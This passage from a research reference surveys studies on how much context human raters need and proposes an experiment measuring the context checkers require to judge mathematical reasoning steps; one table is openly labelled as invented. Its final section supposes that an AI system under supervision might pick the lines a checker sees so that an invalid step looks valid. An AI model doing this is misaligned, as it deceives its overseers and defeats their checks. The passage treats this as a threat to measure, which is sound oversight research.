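A follow-up study, *How Much Context Span is Enough?* (Castilho, 2022), counted the sentences needed to resolve 1,353 ambiguities in 60 English documents for translation into Brazilian Portuguese. The median was two sentences, but the mean was 9.7. The longest distance, 435 sentences, was in a play whose script repeats each character's name at every speech. In 22% of cases the answer came only after the ambiguous sentence, and in 6% it required the whole document. An experiment on reasoning steps should therefore report the full range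 as well as the average, since a few steps that need a lot of context could determine whether a scheme works.

These two studies recorded what people thought they needed, or what an analyst found sufficient. In *Do Context-Aware Translation Models Pay the Right Attention?*, Yin, Fernandes and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy instead. They gave 20 professional translators 400 examples each and varied the context between examples. The translators chose between two French versions of an English sentence, which differed either in a pronoun's gender or in the meaning of an ambiguous word.

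| Context | Correct pronoun | Correct word meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 88.7% |
| Previous English sentence | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| Previous French sentence | 93.0% | 87.5% |
| Previous sentence in both languages | 93.6% | 87.1% |
| Previous five sentences in both languages | 95.9% | 88.7% |

The required context can be read from this table. With a target of 90%, pronouns need one earlier sentence, while even five are not enough for word meanings. With a target of 80%, word meanings need no context. The results for word meanings may be flat partly because some of the "previous" sentences came from the wrong place in the film.

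Which sentences the translators saw mattered more than how many. They were right 96.0% of the time when the text included the noun the pronoun referred to, and 75.4% of the time when it didn't. They were also often confident when they were wrong, so asking checkers whether they have seen enough context is a poor substitute for testing them.

None of these studies tested whether harder texts require more context. The closest is *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), by Läubli, Sennrich and Volk. Raters preferred human translations to machine translations much more strongly when they read whole documents than single sentences. The researchers expected machine translations to become harder to tell from human ones as machines improved, so they recommended showing raters more context.

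### Judging a comment without the one before it

*Toxicity Detection* (Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues, 2020) compared how two separate groups of online workers judged whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussions were toxic, meaning rude enough to drive people away. One group saw only the comment. The other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The groups' verdicts differed on 13 comments (5.2%). Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it.

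Context looks almost irrelevant in this result because most of the comments were harmless under any reading. Of the 20 that at least one group considered toxic, the groups agreed on only seven. Some of the other 13 differences may be ordinary disagreement, because each verdict combined only three people's opinions and the study didn't compare two groups who saw the same thing. An experiment on reasoning steps would also make context look unimportant if most of the steps were obvious.

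A larger follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021), compared new judgments of 10,000 comments from people who saw the previous comment with older judgments from people who had not. The verdict changed for 5.3% of comments, almost the same rate as in the earlier study, but this time context usually made comments seem less toxic. The share of people who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments and rose for 9.6%. The two sets of judgments came from different pools of workers at different times, which could explain part of the difference. Randomly assigning workers from a single pool to see the previous comment or not would avoid this problem.

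Pavlopoulos and colleagues also tried showing workers more of the earlier discussion, but the workers tended to ignore all of it. To make them read the previous comment, the researchers asked whether it was more, less or equally toxic. Checkers who receive a long solution may need a similar prompt.

There is no independent fact about whether a comment is toxic, so the toxicity experiments can show that context changes people's opinions, but not that it makes them more accurate. For most mathematical steps, however, experts can establish the right verdict in advance.

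### Making a sentence or a function stand alone

Another option is to add the context to the sentence itself. "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" makes sense alone once someone replaces "their" with "the Croatia national football team's" and adds "in the FIFA World Cup". In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) asked people who could see the full Wikipedia page to make about 11,000 sentences stand alone in this way. About 31% needed no change, 60% needed small edits, and 9% could not be made to stand alone this way. In a smaller set, the edits made sentences only 24% longer on average. *Get the gist?* (2023) later applied large language models to the same task using only a few examples, so this preparation need not take much human work.

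The figures would probably be worse for reasoning. Choi and colleagues deliberately chose text that was easy to edit, and found that articles on mathematical and medical concepts were harder to edit because they require more background knowledge. People also disagreed about which sentences could stand alone (kappa = 0.30).

In a proof, the same kind of edit could turn "so it is even" into "so q is even, where q² = 2k² and k is a whole number". Choi and colleagues' annotators deleted words such as "therefore", because a sentence can be clear without them. But a person checking a reasoning step has to judge whether the "therefore" is justified, so the edited step must keep it and state the premises.

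In computer code, the natural unit is a function, a named piece of a program that other pieces call. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024), two security researchers spent more than 150 hours examining 300 functions. They confirmed that 151 were vulnerable to attack and concluded that none of the 151 could be identified as vulnerable from its own code alone. One function, for example, divides by a number that other code supplies. It crashes if the number is zero, but only the rest of the program shows whether that can happen. In *Graph Is the Verifier* (2026), an AI judge that also had a summary of each known flaw put the share that needed outside code lower, at 99 of 138, or 72%.

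One remedy is to write the function's assumptions next to it, such as "this number is never zero". The checker then reads one line instead of the rest of the program, though somebody still has to confirm that every caller satisfies the assumption. Similarly, one person can judge a reasoning step from its premises while others check the premises.

Risse and colleagues also found that a simple program counting only words classified functions about as well as the best published methods. Since the functions alone did not contain enough information, the program must have picked up incidental patterns in the data. Checkers of reasoning steps could use similar clues, for example if invalid steps tended to be longer.

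### A proposed experiment on reasoning steps

The following design is this reference's own proposal. It varies context randomly, as Yin and colleagues did, and uses steps of known validity and several levels of difficulty.

Researchers would take 60 steps each from grade-school, competition, olympiad and university problems. Each step would have a valid version and a subtly invalid one. Where possible, the invalid version would be a mistake an AI model had made, and a mathematician would write the valid version by correcting it. The incorrect steps that Pandit and colleagues collected could supply many of the olympiad examples.

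Researchers could use planted errors to measure required context. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for nine kinds of planted errors in grade-school solutions, each using one of four randomly assigned layouts. People who saw plain text were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% for people who saw a diagram of the steps. Everyone could see the full solution, so the study doesn't measure required context, but it shows that the layout must stay the same when the context changes.

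Every checker would see the problem, the step and a list of facts it may use without proof. The problem has to be there so that checkers can recognise a circular argument. Each checker would also see one of the following, chosen at random:

- nothing more
- the step's premises
- the solution so far
- the whole solution
- the whole solution and a correct reference solution

The checker would then say whether the step follows from what came before it, and how confident they are. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) gives an AI verifier the same strict rule about earlier mistakes that Pandit and colleagues use. That rule would not work here, because someone who sees only the premises can't always tell whether the premises are right. Checkers who see later steps would need to be told to judge the step only by the problem and the earlier steps, an instruction *Right Is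 Not Enough* (2025) gives its AI verifier.

No checker would see the same problem twice. If four people judged each version of each step in each of the five conditions, the trial would need 9,600 judgments, which would take 1,600 hours at ten minutes each. A smaller trial with two levels of difficulty and three conditions would take 480 hours, slightly less than Pandit and colleagues spent on annotation.

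At each level and in each condition, 240 judgments would concern valid steps and 240 would concern invalid ones. The researchers would calculate accuracy separately for valid and invalid steps and use the lower figure. If the judgments were independent, an accuracy of 80% based on 240 of them would have a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The actual standard error would be somewhat larger because several people judge the same step.

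The researchers would then fit a curve of accuracy against the number of words of context and find where it reaches 80%. Simple interpolation is enough to show the idea. If accuracy is *a*₁ with *x*₁ words and *a*₂ with *x*₂ words, and 80% lies between them, the required context is about

*x*₁ + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) × (80 − *a*₁) / (*a*₂ − *a*₁)

The order in which context is added affects how much appears to be required. The premises come first because adding less useful lines before them would make the requirement look larger than the smallest context that works.

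### Two invented results

All the numbers in the table are invented. Suppose the premises take up 30 words at every level of difficulty, and the solution so far averages 90 words for easy problems, 200 for medium ones and 500 for hard ones. Whole solutions are twice as long.

| Case | Difficulty | Step alone | Premises | Solution so far | Whole solution | With reference | Words needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
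| Flat | Easy | 50% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 25 |
| | Medium | 48% | 86% | 87% | 87% | 91% | 25 |
| | Hard | 45% | 85% | 86% | 86% | 90% | 26 |
| Rising | Easy | 50% | 86% | 88% | 89% | 92% | 25 |
| | Medium | 48% | 75% | 85% | 87% | 91% | 115 |
| | Hard | 45% | 64% | 84% | 86% | 90% | 406 |

In the flat case, the premises are enough at every difficulty level, although hard solutions are more than five times as long as easy ones. The figures of 25 and 26 words are only interpolations between seeing nothing and seeing all the premises. Showing some checkers half the premises would test these figures.

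In the rising case, accuracy on medium problems goes from 75% with 30 words to 85% with 200, passing 80% at 115 words. Hard problems need about 406 words, which is 41% of the whole solution, compared with 14% for easy problems. Dividing the work among many people would then save less reading as problems got harder.

A third possible result is that accuracy on hard steps never reaches 80%, even with a reference solution. The required context would then be undefined for those checkers, as it was for word meanings in Yin and colleagues' experiment when the target was 90%.

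### Confounds and remedies

Labelling projects tend to hire people with more expertise for harder problems. If this experiment did the same, the experts' background knowledge could hide a growing need for context. The researchers should therefore test what each person knows, then have the same people judge steps at every level. They should also fit separate curves for groups such as undergraduates and mathematicians with PhDs. A glossary could supply missing definitions, as long as its words count as context.

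Harder solutions may also have longer steps, each containing more reasoning. Mathematicians could split all solutions by the same rule, with one inference per step, and researchers could compare steps of similar length. Splitting may reduce the context a step needs, so some checkers should judge the steps as originally written.

A tight time limit would make long contexts look useless, because nobody can read 1,000 words carefully in two minutes. With unlimited time, a skilled checker might solve the whole problem again without needing the context. The researchers could set a generous limit, halve it for a random group, and see whether the context size needed for 80% changes. They should report both the minutes taken and the number of words. Asking checkers to mark the lines they used, as Yin and colleagues asked translators to do, would help show whether they had read the context.

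Errors in harder problems may be subtler, which would lower accuracy even if checkers had enough context. Comparing the table's columns helps separate this from a shortage of context. In the rising case, accuracy on hard steps is 22 points lower than on easy steps when checkers see only the premises, but 2 points lower when they have a reference solution. If the errors were only subtler, the gap would be similar in every column. Accuracy might then never reach 80%, and someone who looked only at the last column could wrongly blame a lack of context. To reduce this problem, the researchers could use only errors that at least 90% of experts find with all the material and plenty of time. The results would then not cover errors that experts often miss.

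A person who knows that a step is invalid will probably list the line that refutes it, and on a short card that line is a strong hint. The people who choose the premises should therefore see both versions of the step without knowing which is valid, and make one list for both. In the logarithm problem, for example, the list would include the fact that x is greater than 1, which the mistaken student forgot.

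Several people should make these lists independently, because connections between steps can be hard to trace. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people who judged causal links between sentences written by an AI model were right only 29% of the time. Finding premises is a different task, because a line can logically support the next one even if the model didn't use it to produce that next line. Another group of checkers could receive random earlier lines of the same total length, to test whether the premises help or any extra text would.

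Finally, the researchers should test whether a program that only counts words can tell valid steps from invalid ones. If it does better than chance, they should rewrite the steps. The group that sees only the step provides a second check, although some errors, such as bad arithmetic, are visible without context.

### When an adversary chooses the context

An experiment with honestly chosen premises tests the best case. An AI system under supervision might instead show the lines that make a bad step look good, much as the dishonest consultants in Michael and colleagues' reading experiment chose their quotes. Poor context can also affect judgments unintentionally. According to *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, bad translations of the surrounding sentences can change the score people give to a single sentence.

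The experiment should therefore include a condition in which an adversary who knows whether the step is valid chooses the context to make the checker get it wrong. The adversary could use only real lines from the solution so far, and no more words than the honest list of premises. They could leave out a premise that a valid step needs, or the line that refutes an invalid one. If accuracy on hard steps were 85% with 30 honestly chosen words and 50% with 30 words from the adversary, 30 words would be enough only if the checker could trust whoever chose them.

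Raising the word limit may not help much. If the solution so far is 500 words long and a step depends on one 15-word line in it, the adversary can leave out that line until the limit exceeds 485 words. The required context when an adversary chooses the lines could therefore be nearly the whole solution so far, even for a step with a single premise. A second person who wants the checker to be right could supply the missing line at once, so another group should receive lines from both the adversary and this second person.

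Researchers could also let checkers ask for more context. In *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020), evaluators saw the neighbouring sentences and could open the full document if these weren't enough. Castilho and colleagues recommended a similar arrangement. If half the checkers in each group could request any earlier line, the words in those lines would count towards the context, and researchers could see how much of the adversary's advantage disappeared. This would also test Wei Dai's worry that people who see too little often don't realise anything is missing. If he is right, checkers who need more context will often not ask for it.
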